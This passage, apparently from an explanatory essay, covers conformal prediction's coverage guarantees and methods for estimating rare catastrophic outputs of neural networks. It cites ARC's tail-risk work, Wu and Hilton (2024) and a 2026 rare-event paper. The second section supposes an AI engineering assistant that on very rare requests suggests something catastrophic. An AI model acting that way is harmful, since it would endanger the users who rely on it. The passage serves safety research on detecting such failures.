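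This argument doesn't assume that the model is correct, so conformal prediction, unlike most of the other methods here, protects against misspecification, but only on average over inputs. Sets that always contained the outcome for 90% of inputs and never for the other 10% would satisfy a 90% guarantee. Conformal prediction therefore addresses the tail over outcomes, pooled over all inputs, but doesn't solve the problem of local errors.

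Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, measured this problem for four conformal methods with a 90% coverage target. They used three data sets where each input's label probabilities are known or can be estimated from several annotators. The prediction sets contained the outcome in 86% to 92% of cases overall, but reached 90% coverage at only 61% to 81% of inputs. Because 89% coverage at an input counts as a failure, the second range measures how common the shortfalls were but not how large.

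The method takes little computation because it needs only one prediction for each example set aside. But rare events require many examples. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999, because with fewer, the position in step 3 would be past the end of the list and the set would have to include every possible outcome. A 99.9999% guarantee would need at least 999,999.

### Rare behaviour of one fixed network

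A network can also behave well on almost every input but fail badly on a few. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that is usually safe but might, on very rare requests, suggest something catastrophic. The research group wants to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

where M is the network, D is a distribution over inputs, and C is a detector that outputs 1 if the network's response would be catastrophic.

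This tail is over inputs, because the weights of M are fixed and only the request is random. A posterior can have a tail over outputs even at a single input. Suppose that 99% of the networks in a posterior fail on one input in a billion, and 1% fail on one in a hundred. The posterior average failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. But if a company deploys one network from the larger group, it will fail on only one input in a billion.

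The group hopes to estimate such probabilities without finding a single input that causes a failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they tend to occur together, the probability could be far higher.

One of the group's methods passes a Gaussian through the network, matching the mean and covariance at each layer. This is moment propagation with random inputs instead of random weights, and it has the same weakness in the tails. When the group described this work, its methods had not beaten importance sampling over inputs.

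*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that, on small language models, importance sampling did better than fitting a distribution to the model's output scores and extrapolating into its tail. Both did better than simple random sampling. Wu and Hilton write that stronger guarantees about the worst cases will need new methods.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. If one input in ten reaches the first step, and one in ten of those at each step reaches the next, the probability of reaching the ninth step is 10^−9. The paper also introduces a scoring rule for comparing such estimates, since underestimates can lead to missed failures and overestimates to false alarms.
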